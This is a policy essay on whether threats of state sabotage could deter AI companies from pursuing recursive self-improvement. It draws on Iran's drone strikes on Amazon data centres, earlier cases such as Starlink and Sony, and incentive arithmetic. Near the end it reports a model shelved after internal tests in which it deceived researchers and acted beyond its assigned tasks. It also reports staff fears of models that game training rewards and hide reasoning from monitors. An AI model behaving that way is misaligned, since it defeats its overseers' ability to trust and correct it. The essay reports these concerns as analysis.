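On 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, the same day. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on the public cloud.

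AWS reported structural damage and power failures, and water used to put out the fires caused more damage (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The disruption stayed fairly local. Amazon groups its data centres so that others nearby can take over when one fails, although an IT professor told Chan that losing several in one group could leave too little capacity. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East. Amazon estimated that full restoration would probably take months, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

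Physical damage to a data centre can have much wider effects when customers have no copies of their data elsewhere. An accidental fire at a French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility. It said it acted because the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to Lawfare. About ten days later, an Iranian news agency published a list of nearly 30 further sites in the region. The list included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", The Intercept (2026) reported.

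On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American companies "legitimate targets", advised their employees to evacuate and gave a time after which attacks might begin. The list included aerospace and finance companies, according to Firstpost's *Why is Iran targeting Gulf data centres?* (2026). The next day another Iranian strike reportedly damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company. On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech.

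Iran lost data centres too. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah.

A separate American response on Amazon's behalf is hard to identify because the United States was already bombing Iran. Nothing in the public record suggests that Washington asked Amazon to do less for the military. Amazon is also unlikely to receive compensation. Tech Policy Press cites a case from the Spanish-American War of 1898, in which American forces cut a private company's telegraph cables in Cuba. A tribunal later held that the United States owed the company nothing, because the company's contracts with Spain obliged it to carry official messages.

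### Why Iran chose data centres

RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the two Emirati sites. Iran's drones were accurate enough to find a large building, and the later list of targets fits that reading. The Georgia Tech article also describes the strikes as deliberate, but gives reasons to doubt that they were part of a campaign against computing. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries. Only a small share of those that got past the defences hit data centres, while others hit airports and hotels. Data centres are big, fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets.

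The Guards' account is not reliable enough to settle this, because a military force that damages something valuable by accident may well prefer to say it did so deliberately. Another Iranian news agency, Fars, said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how it supported the enemy. AWS said only that a drone had landed near that site.

RUSI offers three explanations, which could all be true together:

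- **Cost.** Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and drone strikes damage their reputation as safe places to invest. Attacks on American technology companies also put pressure on the US stock market, and so on President Trump's economic plans.
- **Military capability.** Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military, and both share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft and Oracle. Iran might have hoped to interrupt military work, or to learn from the effects whether there was any.
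- **Disruption.** When payments and banking apps stop working, ordinary people feel the war.

The military explanation is weaker than Iran's statements suggest. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these data centres. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep military data in the country or on American bases, and the legal researchers quoted in the Georgia Tech article knew of no exception for the Gulf. AWS declined to comment. The economic explanation fits the rest of the war better. Just Security describes Israeli strikes on Iranian oil depots and retaliatory Iranian strikes on Gulf refineries. It also says the two sides' attacks damaged banks, ports and desalination plants as well as data centres.

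Even so, Iran had reason to connect AI companies with the attacks on it. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to help assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. ICT4Peace notes that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped these forces find and rank roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Yet Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products two days before the drones hit Amazon. Claude's use in the war would have given an Iranian officer little reason to suspect that Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict.

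The law of armed conflict applied to the strikes whether or not Iran was entitled to fight, as Just Security explains. Under that law, a force may attack a civilian company's building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with that advantage. A data centre that serves both military and civilian customers can meet these conditions, but an attacker can rarely check whether it does, because cloud companies do not publish where they keep each customer's work and can move it between sites.

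Lawyers disagree about how far the exception should go. SMEX argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks whether the data itself could be a target, and whether staff might lose their civilian protection by taking a direct part in the fighting.

These rules would be a poor fit for MAIM even in wartime. They could allow an attack on a data centre running an ordinary chatbot that helps an army choose targets, but would probably protect, as a civilian building, one running an intelligence recursion with no military customer, which supporters of MAIM consider far more dangerous.

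### Satellites over Ukraine and the Chinese space station

SpaceX has drawn complaints from both China and Russia over Starlink, its satellite internet service. In December 2021, China told the UN secretary-general that its space station had twice that year had to steer away from Starlink satellites. China held the United States responsible, citing the Outer Space Treaty's rule that states answer for their companies' activities in space. The United States replied the next month that it had seen no significant risk of collision and so had no reason to send a warning, and SpaceX kept launching satellites.

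China complained about traffic safety and asked another government to supervise its company better, without threatening anyone. This is the most orderly of the cases, but it depended on a treaty, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

In October 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that the United States and its allies were using commercial satellites for military purposes there. He warned that this "quasi-civilian" infrastructure could become a legitimate target for retaliation. Starlink was the obvious example because Ukrainian troops relied on it to communicate. The White House said the next day that the United States would respond to any attack on American infrastructure. Russia has tried to jam Starlink's signals but is not publicly known to have destroyed any of its satellites.

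The Russian ambassador in Washington seems to have achieved more by talking privately to Elon Musk. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the ambassador told him that a Ukrainian attack on Crimea could lead to a nuclear response. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a naval drone attack. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

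This is the clearest known case of a foreign warning working by the direct route, but Musk gave up very little. SpaceX lost no important customer or product, and he already feared a wider war. Abandoning an expensive research programme would be a much greater sacrifice.

### North Korea and Sony Pictures

North Korea tried to influence Sony Pictures, an American company, through the US government before anyone attacked the company. In June 2014 North Korea's UN ambassador wrote to the secretary-general about *The Interview*, the studio's comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. He called the film an act of war and demanded that the American authorities ban it. They did not, and the First Amendment would almost certainly have prevented a ban.

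That November, hackers wiped thousands of Sony's computers and published its emails, staff records and unreleased films. In December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed *The Interview*. The big cinema chains dropped it, and Sony cancelled the release on 17 December. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

President Obama said that Sony had made a mistake by giving in and promised a proportionate response. On 2 January 2015 his administration imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals. By then Sony had changed its mind and released the film online and in several hundred independent cinemas. It estimated the cost of investigation and repairs at about $35 million for the financial year, a manageable sum for a company of its size.

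The demand to Washington failed completely. The threat to the companies worked for about a week, until their own government urged them to resist it. An American president might react the same way if China threatened an AI laboratory, particularly since AI companies can also argue that their work is protected expression. But a president who believed that recursive self-improvement might escape human control would have his own reason to stop it. Obama had no such reason to stop the film, a comedy that endangered nobody in the United States.

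### How Washington classifies Chinese companies

The United States has gone further than most countries in treating a rival's private companies as part of the rival's armed forces. A 2021 law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The law covers companies that the Chinese army owns or controls. Companies also qualify, even if they make no weapons, when they contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian business and the army.

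In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and develops its own AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent's shares fell about 7% in a day. The company called the listing a mistake, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Since June 2026 the law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies. The ban costs Tencent little directly, but the label can frighten investors and business partners.

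The evidence for listing a company can be weak, as an earlier case shows. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a previous version of the list, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The Pentagon's reasons included a Chinese government award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in AI and 5G networks. A federal judge suspended the listing in March, noting that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and the Pentagon dropped it in May.

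The Commerce Department came closest to penalising AI research itself in January 2025, when it restricted exports to Zhipu, now Z.ai, because, it said, the company's advanced AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. It continued to release models and sold shares in Hong Kong a year later. Limits on chip sales to China are also meant to slow progress in advanced AI, but across the whole industry.

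American officials also complain about how Chinese companies build their models. According to *美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企 中方回应 呼吁中美加强合作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, an American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of taking technology from American models, and called this a "core" strategy of Chinese AI companies. When the French news agency AFP asked China's foreign ministry about the accusation in September 2026, Beijing called for more cooperation.

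### What would have satisfied the attacker

The table sets out what each company faced and what might have ended the dispute.

| Target | Main complaint | What might have satisfied the other state | Response of the company's home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | Alleged support for enemy forces, with economic pressure a likely motive | Unclear, perhaps leaving the Gulf | Already at war with Iran |
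| Starlink, 2021 | Danger to Chinese astronauts | Better warnings and steering | Denied that there had been a significant risk |
| Commercial satellites, 2022 | Service to Ukraine's army | Ending that service | Promised to respond to any attack |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | A film about killing Kim Jong Un | Withdrawing the film | Imposed sanctions and urged Sony to resist |
| Tencent, 2025 | Alleged links to China's military | Ending the links, or disproving them | Protested |
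| Zhipu, 2025 | AI research said to help China's military | Unclear | Protested |

Rivals targeted most of these companies for serving a military or because damaging them would hurt a country's economy. Only Zhipu was targeted for its AI research. Even then, the United States objected to the military use of that research, not to the danger of an AI that improves itself, and it used trade restrictions rather than sabotage.

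Home governments took their companies' side in every case where they made a clear choice. None is known to have restrained a company because a rival demanded it. This is discouraging for the indirect route, but the sample is small. The governments also mostly approved of what the companies were doing, or at least saw no harm in it, and they might feel differently about a recursion.

Iran's strikes still give supporters of MAIM some useful evidence. Barnett and Scher left open whether states had sabotaged private companies, and Iran has now attacked one, Amazon, with drones. Iran did not show that Amazon was acting for Washington, and apparently did not know what the buildings were being used for. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones also reportedly struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes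 a Lawful Target* describes the warehouses as having no apparent connection to the conflict. These attacks show that companies cannot rely on private ownership to protect them from a hostile state.

But Iran was already under bombardment and had little to lose by hitting Amazon. China would be at peace, and would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power, probably by attacking American territory. Iran's targets were in two small states that host American companies. Its drones caused months of repairs but did not force Amazon out of business or, as far as anyone has shown, deprive American forces of AI. And when the Guards told the employees of 18 companies to leave, they were warning of danger and did not ask the companies to give up any particular kind of work. The strikes are good evidence that states can and will damage corporate data centres in a war, but much weaker evidence that a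 peacetime threat could stop a research project.

### The threat that nobody has made

If MAIM already describes how states behave, rivals should by now be issuing warnings about American companies' plans. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so rivals know its target date. Such a system would not necessarily be a recursion, since people could still choose its projects and approve what it built, but it would be close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

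No government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage OpenAI, or any other company, in order to stop its AI research.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article about AI on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. It would have been a natural place for such a threat, since Chen runs the country's main civilian intelligence service and Bloomberg called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, in a report that Business Standard carried as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen mentioned neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's calls for restraint.

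Chen's greatest worry was that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and propaganda, and so endanger the Communist Party's rule. He also warned that AI makes it easier to find software flaws and write malicious programs, that foreign spies use it to collect Chinese data, and that algorithms increasingly determine the accuracy of military strikes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists his proposed remedies, which would all apply inside China, including stricter security reviews, a national platform to monitor risks and new laws on AI research. He opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers" abroad, but the published accounts of his article mention no red line for foreign laboratories or penalty for crossing one.

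Chen's concerns also differ from those behind MAIM. He mostly feared what adversaries could do with AI tools, many of which already exist. A state with those fears would want better cyber defences and tighter control of information. It would have no special reason to attack a laboratory whose AI systems were designing their successors.

Other Chinese officials were dismissive. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked on 14 September about American companies' claims that Chinese AI was a threat, said that spreading such stories served nobody's interests. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering", and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing also dismissed the calls for a slowdown. A government that wanted to deter American research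 could easily have endorsed those calls.

The most explicit public discussion of sabotage comes from outside government and concerns Chinese data centres. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Stokes also considers what a country that had fallen behind might do, including sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. According to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

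At an online event on 4 September, Stokes discussed options that included physical strikes, but admitted that these could lead to full-scale war. The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat any such strike as a declaration of war. According to yam News' *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he called for China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against the United States itself.

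Neither man was speaking for his government. Their exchange supports the view that ownership would matter little in a crisis, since Stokes wrote of China's AGI without limiting himself to state projects and Hu was ready to hit American companies' buildings in return. It gives less reason to expect restraint. Hu responded to a proposed attack on Chinese AI by threatening retaliation and calling for more nuclear weapons, and he did not suggest that Chinese laboratories should avoid research that might provoke an attack.

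### Reading the silence

China's silence has several innocent explanations. No company has announced a recursion, in which AI autonomously develops better AI, so a rival may see nothing yet to punish. Chinese leaders may doubt that large language models will ever lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's. China also has its own labs to protect, since a threat against OpenAI would invite one against DeepSeek.

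Governments may also be making threats in private. The new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing would be a suitable place to make one, and neither side would have to make the threat public.

How much the silence should count depends on how likely a threat would be to become public. Suppose an observer first thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing has decided to deter American AI research with threats of sabotage, and a 50% chance that the outside world would have heard about it by now. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate to 25%:

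*(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25*

If the news had only a 10% chance of getting out, the estimate would fall much less, to 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of a publicly known threat counts against MAIM without refuting it.

Covert sabotage could be even harder to see. When Russia attacked the American satellite company Viasat in February 2022, tens of thousands of customers lost their internet connections, so the disruption was soon obvious. The United States and its allies still took until May to blame Russia publicly. No customers depend on a model that is still in training, and hardware faults interrupt large training runs often enough that one more would attract little attention. If the company discovered sabotage, it might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, or its government might ask it to stay silent to avoid revealing how officials had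 identified the culprit. Someone could therefore have already sabotaged a frontier laboratory without the public knowing.

Secret sabotage deters only if someone in the company or its government recognises it and acts differently as a result. OpenAI has shown no sign of this. It announced its March 2028 target, which a company that had received a credible warning would have had good reason to keep secret.

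## How a threat of sabotage changes a company's incentives

Arithmetic can show what a threat of sabotage would have to outweigh before a company gave up its most valuable research. The numbers below are invented and measure value to the company in arbitrary points, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

### One company under threat

Suppose a company can either race, which here means attempting an intelligence recursion, or hold back and sell less risky AI. Racing is worth *V* = 100 if nobody interferes, and restraint is worth *R* = 60. If a rival sabotages the project, the company gets none of the 100 points and loses a further *L* = 50 in ruined equipment and lost business. If the probability of sabotage is *s*, the company does better on average by racing when

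*(1 − s)V − sL > R*

With these numbers, racing is worth *100 − 150s*, so restraint is better once *s* exceeds 40/150, or about 27%. A rival could therefore deter this company even if sabotage would probably fail, provided the company believed the threat and expected to be safe if it held back.

If the government promises to cover 80% of *L*, the company's own loss falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold rises to 40/110, or about 36%. If the risk is 30%, the promise changes the company's best choice from restraint to racing.

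Private insurance would have this effect only if premiums were too low to cover the insurer's payouts. An insurer that paid out 40 points after an attack would need an average premium of *40s* to break even. With that premium, racing is again worth *100 − 150s*, and the threshold returns to 27%.

### Four companies under the same threat

So far, only a company that races has faced the threat. Suppose there are four companies and sabotage hits all of them at once, perhaps because they share data centres and suppliers. Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to every company's risk of sabotage. A company that holds back can now lose its 60 points and another 50, so restraint is worth *60 − 110s*.

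| Other companies racing | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Advantage of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 (10% risk) | 60 (no risk) | 25 |
| One | 70 (20% risk) | 49 (10% risk) | 21 |
| Two | 55 (30% risk) | 38 (20% risk) | 17 |
| Three | 40 (40% risk) | 27 (30% risk) | 13 |

A company does better by racing, whatever the others do. If all four race, each gets 40. A company that holds back while the other three race gets only 27, because it gives up the prize and still faces the danger its competitors have created. If all four hold back, each gets 60, so they would all be better off than if they all raced, but each still has a reason to race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

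When all four companies are racing, the risk of sabotage is 40%, well above the 27% that would have stopped a single company. The threat still fails to stop them because a company that drops out lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points.

Something similar may already happen with the dangers of AI itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but his company keeps building more powerful models. That is easier to understand if he thinks most of the danger would remain even if Anthropic stopped. A company that thought the same about foreign sabotage would probably keep building too.

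More precise targeting would make the threat work better. Suppose each racer faces a 40% risk, so that racing is worth 40, while the rival tries to spare companies that stop. Stopping is then the better choice as long as the risk to a company that stops is below 20/110, or about 18%. That leaves the rival room for some mistakes, but a company that shares a building with a racer could easily face a higher risk. Pauly argues that a target has to expect to be safer if it gives in, and this example gives a rough estimate of how much safer.

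A host government could get the same result with a fine. Racing gives a company an advantage of at most 25 points in the table, so a fine worth more than that would make restraint the better choice in every row. Each company would get 60 points instead of 40, and would have reason to welcome the rule if it trusted the government to enforce it against the others. A voluntary agreement is weaker because a company that breaks it alone gets 85 points. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would need a comparable penalty on recursion.

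American companies would also want to know that an agreement to stop was legal. CNAS recommends official guidance on when AI companies can coordinate on safety without breaking competition law.

### What the example leaves out

Restraint may be worth much less than 60 if competitors don't hold back too, because they could take most of the market. If *R* were 30, the threshold for a precisely aimed threat would rise from 27% to 70/150, or about 47%.

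Anthropic seems to see its position this way. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without this. A company that believes this will accept a high risk of sabotage.

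Sabotage may also delay a project for months without destroying it. More than six months after Iran's strikes, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three Emirati zones, according to Dalatey (2026), in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*.

According to CNAS, a leading AI model earns good money only briefly, because within a few months a competitor usually releases a better one and somebody offers a free open-weight model of similar quality. A developer that lost six months while its competitors kept working could miss a whole generation of products. If sabotage delayed every developer by six months, none would fall behind the others, and each would lose less. Indiscriminate sabotage therefore has a second weakness. Besides punishing companies that hold back, it does less commercial damage to those that race than targeted sabotage would.

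Recursive self-improvement is also more attractive to developers who expect competitors to overtake their models every few months. CNAS describes how a company that achieved it might turn a small technical lead into a growing one and capture the whole market.

Competition could have the opposite effect if copying were easy enough. CNAS notes that leading companies have little commercial reason to pay for the next advance when cheaper competitors can quickly reproduce each one. Open-weight models already have about 30% of the market by one estimate, and they cost roughly a tenth as much as closed ones. Easy copying could slow frontier research without any threat from a foreign government, but it would not discourage a company that expected to keep the results of its recursion secret.

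The example also assumes that the developer owns everything it uses. In practice, a cloud company often owns the data centre and has less to gain from a recursion. Suppose the owner would earn 20 points from a tenant running a recursion and 15 from an ordinary tenant, and would lose 50 if an attack destroyed the site. The owner should turn down the riskier tenant once the chance of an attack exceeds 5/70, or about 7%, whereas the developer would keep going until the risk reached 27%.

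A threat might therefore work better on the owners of data centres than on AI developers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold stakes in the developers they serve, so they would share in the gains if those developers succeeded. An owner also may not know which of its tenants is running a recursion.

Finally, *s* is the company's estimate of the risk of sabotage, which may be far from the truth. Managers who have never heard from the foreign government may assume the risk is close to zero, and the calculation then favours racing, however capable the saboteurs are.

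### Who would pay for the damage

A company's loss from sabotage depends partly on its insurance. Property policies usually exclude war, so a data centre's owner cannot count on an ordinary policy to cover a missile or drone strike. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, says that policies written for physical damage seldom pay for a data-centre outage. A company may therefore be uninsured against a cyberattack that ruins months of training but leaves the building intact. Wood adds that three financial regulators have given different answers on data-centre risk, none of which settles who pays for an outage.

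Insurers and their customers have gone to court over whether a state's cyberattack counts as war. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. That year the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

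Because of these exclusions, the attacker's identity matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. A company might recover its losses from an attack by unknown criminals but get nothing if a foreign government carried out the same attack. Covert sabotage could then cost the company less than sabotage that a state admitted.

The sums are also large for the insurance industry. The broker Howden mapped American data centres against ten years of severe weather. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, reports that the data centres in the 20 most exposed locations bring in about $16 billion a year, comparable to the entire global cyber insurance market. A single large AI data centre can cost more than that. Howden also found that exposure to war is concentrated in ways that individual insurance programmes do not capture, so an insurer might discover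 too late that several of its customers depend on the same place.

Some large insurers have also begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they cannot measure the risk, CNAS reports. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerned harm caused by AI, not damage to a data centre, but it suggests that a company planning a recursion would find little cover of any kind.

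All this should strengthen the direct route, since a company that bears its own losses has more reason to avoid them, but a government rescue would weaken it. Under a programme set up after the attacks of September 2001, the US government pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible when it certifies an attack as terrorism. It is unclear whether officials would use the programme for peacetime sabotage by a foreign state, though they might feel obliged to help in some way. CNAS warns that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, and that trouble at one important company could spread quickly because AI companies invest in and buy from one another. Managers who expected a rescue would take more risk, as the company in the example does when the government covers 80% of its loss.

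### Paying for protection

A threatened company can also spend money on security. If the company in the first example faces a 35% risk of sabotage, racing is worth 47.5 points, so it should hold back. But if it could reduce the risk to 20% by spending 5 points on protection, racing would be worth 65 points after that expense. The company would then race, and the threat would have improved its security without stopping its research.

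There is little public evidence on security spending, but one case fits this pattern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A company that delays training for this reason accepts a setback, but still intends to train the model once the protection is ready.

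Anthropic's security worries seem to be largely about theft. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the prospectus, reports that the company called its model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Some precautions, such as limiting who can reach the weights, protect against both theft and sabotage, but others help with only one. Backup copies, for example, make sabotage less damaging but give thieves more places to steal from. A company that fears theft most may therefore keep few copies and remain easier to sabotage than one would expect from its security budget.

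### Where companies build after the Gulf strikes

Before 2026, companies rarely gave much thought to war when choosing sites for commercial data centres. They planned mainly for equipment faults, power cuts and natural disasters, according to Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire?* (2026). After Iran's attacks on Amazon, PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) told investors that trillions of dollars of investment in AI data centres faced growing geopolitical and security risks.

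The Gulf remained commercially attractive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published five months after the first strikes, lists the region's advantages as cheap energy, investment from Emirati and Saudi sovereign wealth funds, and permissive siting rules. In parts of the United States, by contrast, a new site can wait years for a grid connection, and some counties have stopped approving data centres.

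Companies could try to make Gulf sites safer by building underground or buying drone jammers and air defences. Brookings considers these measures costly and doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply.

Companies threatened with sabotage may prefer to move some of their work. Services that answer users' questions run faster if the computers are nearby, but Brookings notes that training depends far less on location. A developer that feared an attack in the Gulf could keep only customer services there and train its models elsewhere. The threat would then change where the research happened without stopping it. A threat against all of the developer's sites would be harder to avoid, but it would mean threatening to attack the United States.

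Developers of American data centres already accept some physical danger to get electricity. Rosanes cites figures from the insurer FM showing that 64% of the capacity under construction in the United States in 2026 is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia. Much of this construction is moving to inland areas with more tornadoes and hail. Stuart Adam of Howden says developers often choose such places for their power and space despite the weather.

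Unlike the risk of a tornado, the threat of sabotage depends on the research done inside a data centre, so a company could avoid the danger by giving up a recursion. Companies will miss this if they treat sabotage as general political risk, or as one more local hazard to add to the cost of building.

### What investors hear

Nolan reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

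Several of the warnings concern China. Zhou mentions theft of model weights, attempts to copy models by systematically querying them, and a conflict over Taiwan that could disrupt chip supplies for years. Anthropic also warned that the US government could repeat its June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of the seven main points Zhou draws from the prospectus concerns an attack meant to stop Anthropic's research. Zhou's summary suggests that Anthropic wants investors to see China more as a thief and competitor than as a saboteur.

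The prospectus is also harder for foreign governments to dismiss as salesmanship than an interview with an AI executive, because American law penalises companies whose prospectuses mislead investors. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, foreign intelligence services can now learn from the prospectus that the company is relying on the activity MAIM is meant to deter.

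Investors had reasons to want such a plan. In 2019 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. By the spring of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and CNAS found that the question of how they would make a profit had become more urgent. Documents prepared for investors forecast that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. A company whose profits are years away has to persuade people that something very valuable is coming.

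Deals within the industry can hide the true level of demand and make companies seem worth more than they are. CNAS gives the example of Nvidia, which invested in OpenAI while OpenAI committed to buying Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic said less about the reasons for caution. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look as much like a normal business as possible. A rival that judges a company by its fundraising may therefore overestimate its ambitions and see too little evidence of its restraint.

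Investors can also discourage spending. The big cloud companies' share prices fell early in 2026 after the companies announced plans to spend $660 billion on data centres, more than investors had expected (CNAS suggests the fall may have been a warning). If shareholders believed that a foreign power would probably sabotage a recursion, they might react the same way, and the threat would then put pressure on the company without any order from its government.

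At Anthropic, though, unhappy shareholders would have limited power. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it had raised, so it could keep operating for some time without raising more.

Debt and long contracts make it harder for a company to stop. Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), or closer to $800 billion according to Mowshowitz. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing a payment on one could trigger defaults on others. A company that gave up its most promising research might lose the revenue it needs to make these payments. In the example, the contracts reduce the value of restraint, which makes the company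 harder to deter.

### Why companies have held back

AI companies sometimes delay or withhold a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in OpenAI's internal tests.

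OpenAI cancelled a model that it had planned to launch in October, but this did not keep the company from improving its next one. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic has become less willing to promise restraint on its own, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz found a similar position in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will accept outside evaluators internally but thinks any wider slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

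Anthropic does not want to stop alone, which is how a company in the four-company example would behave, since holding back alone gives it the worst result in the table. But ordinary competition is enough to explain this, because even with no risk of sabotage, racing in the example is worth 100 and restraint 60. Anthropic's position is therefore not evidence that companies are responding to sabotage.

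The debate has since spread among the companies' employees. In November Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. They worried about models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

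Executives have expressed some of the same concerns. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Several employees still feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Nothing in the public record suggests that fear of sabotage influenced any of these decisions. A company might hide such a fear, but the failed tests are enough to explain why OpenAI shelved its model, and a developer has obvious reasons not to sell a product that deceives its own staff. Anthropic's delay for extra security comes closest to a response to an outside attacker, but the concern may have been theft rather than sabotage.

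These cases suggest that companies respond most readily to dangers they can see in their own tests. A foreign government worried about losing control of AI would be raising a problem many employees already take seriously, and its threat might strengthen their case for stopping. If it complained mainly about American dominance, it would find far fewer allies inside an American company, and managers could more easily dismiss internal critics as helping a foreign power.

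### Whether internal-only models would calm a rival

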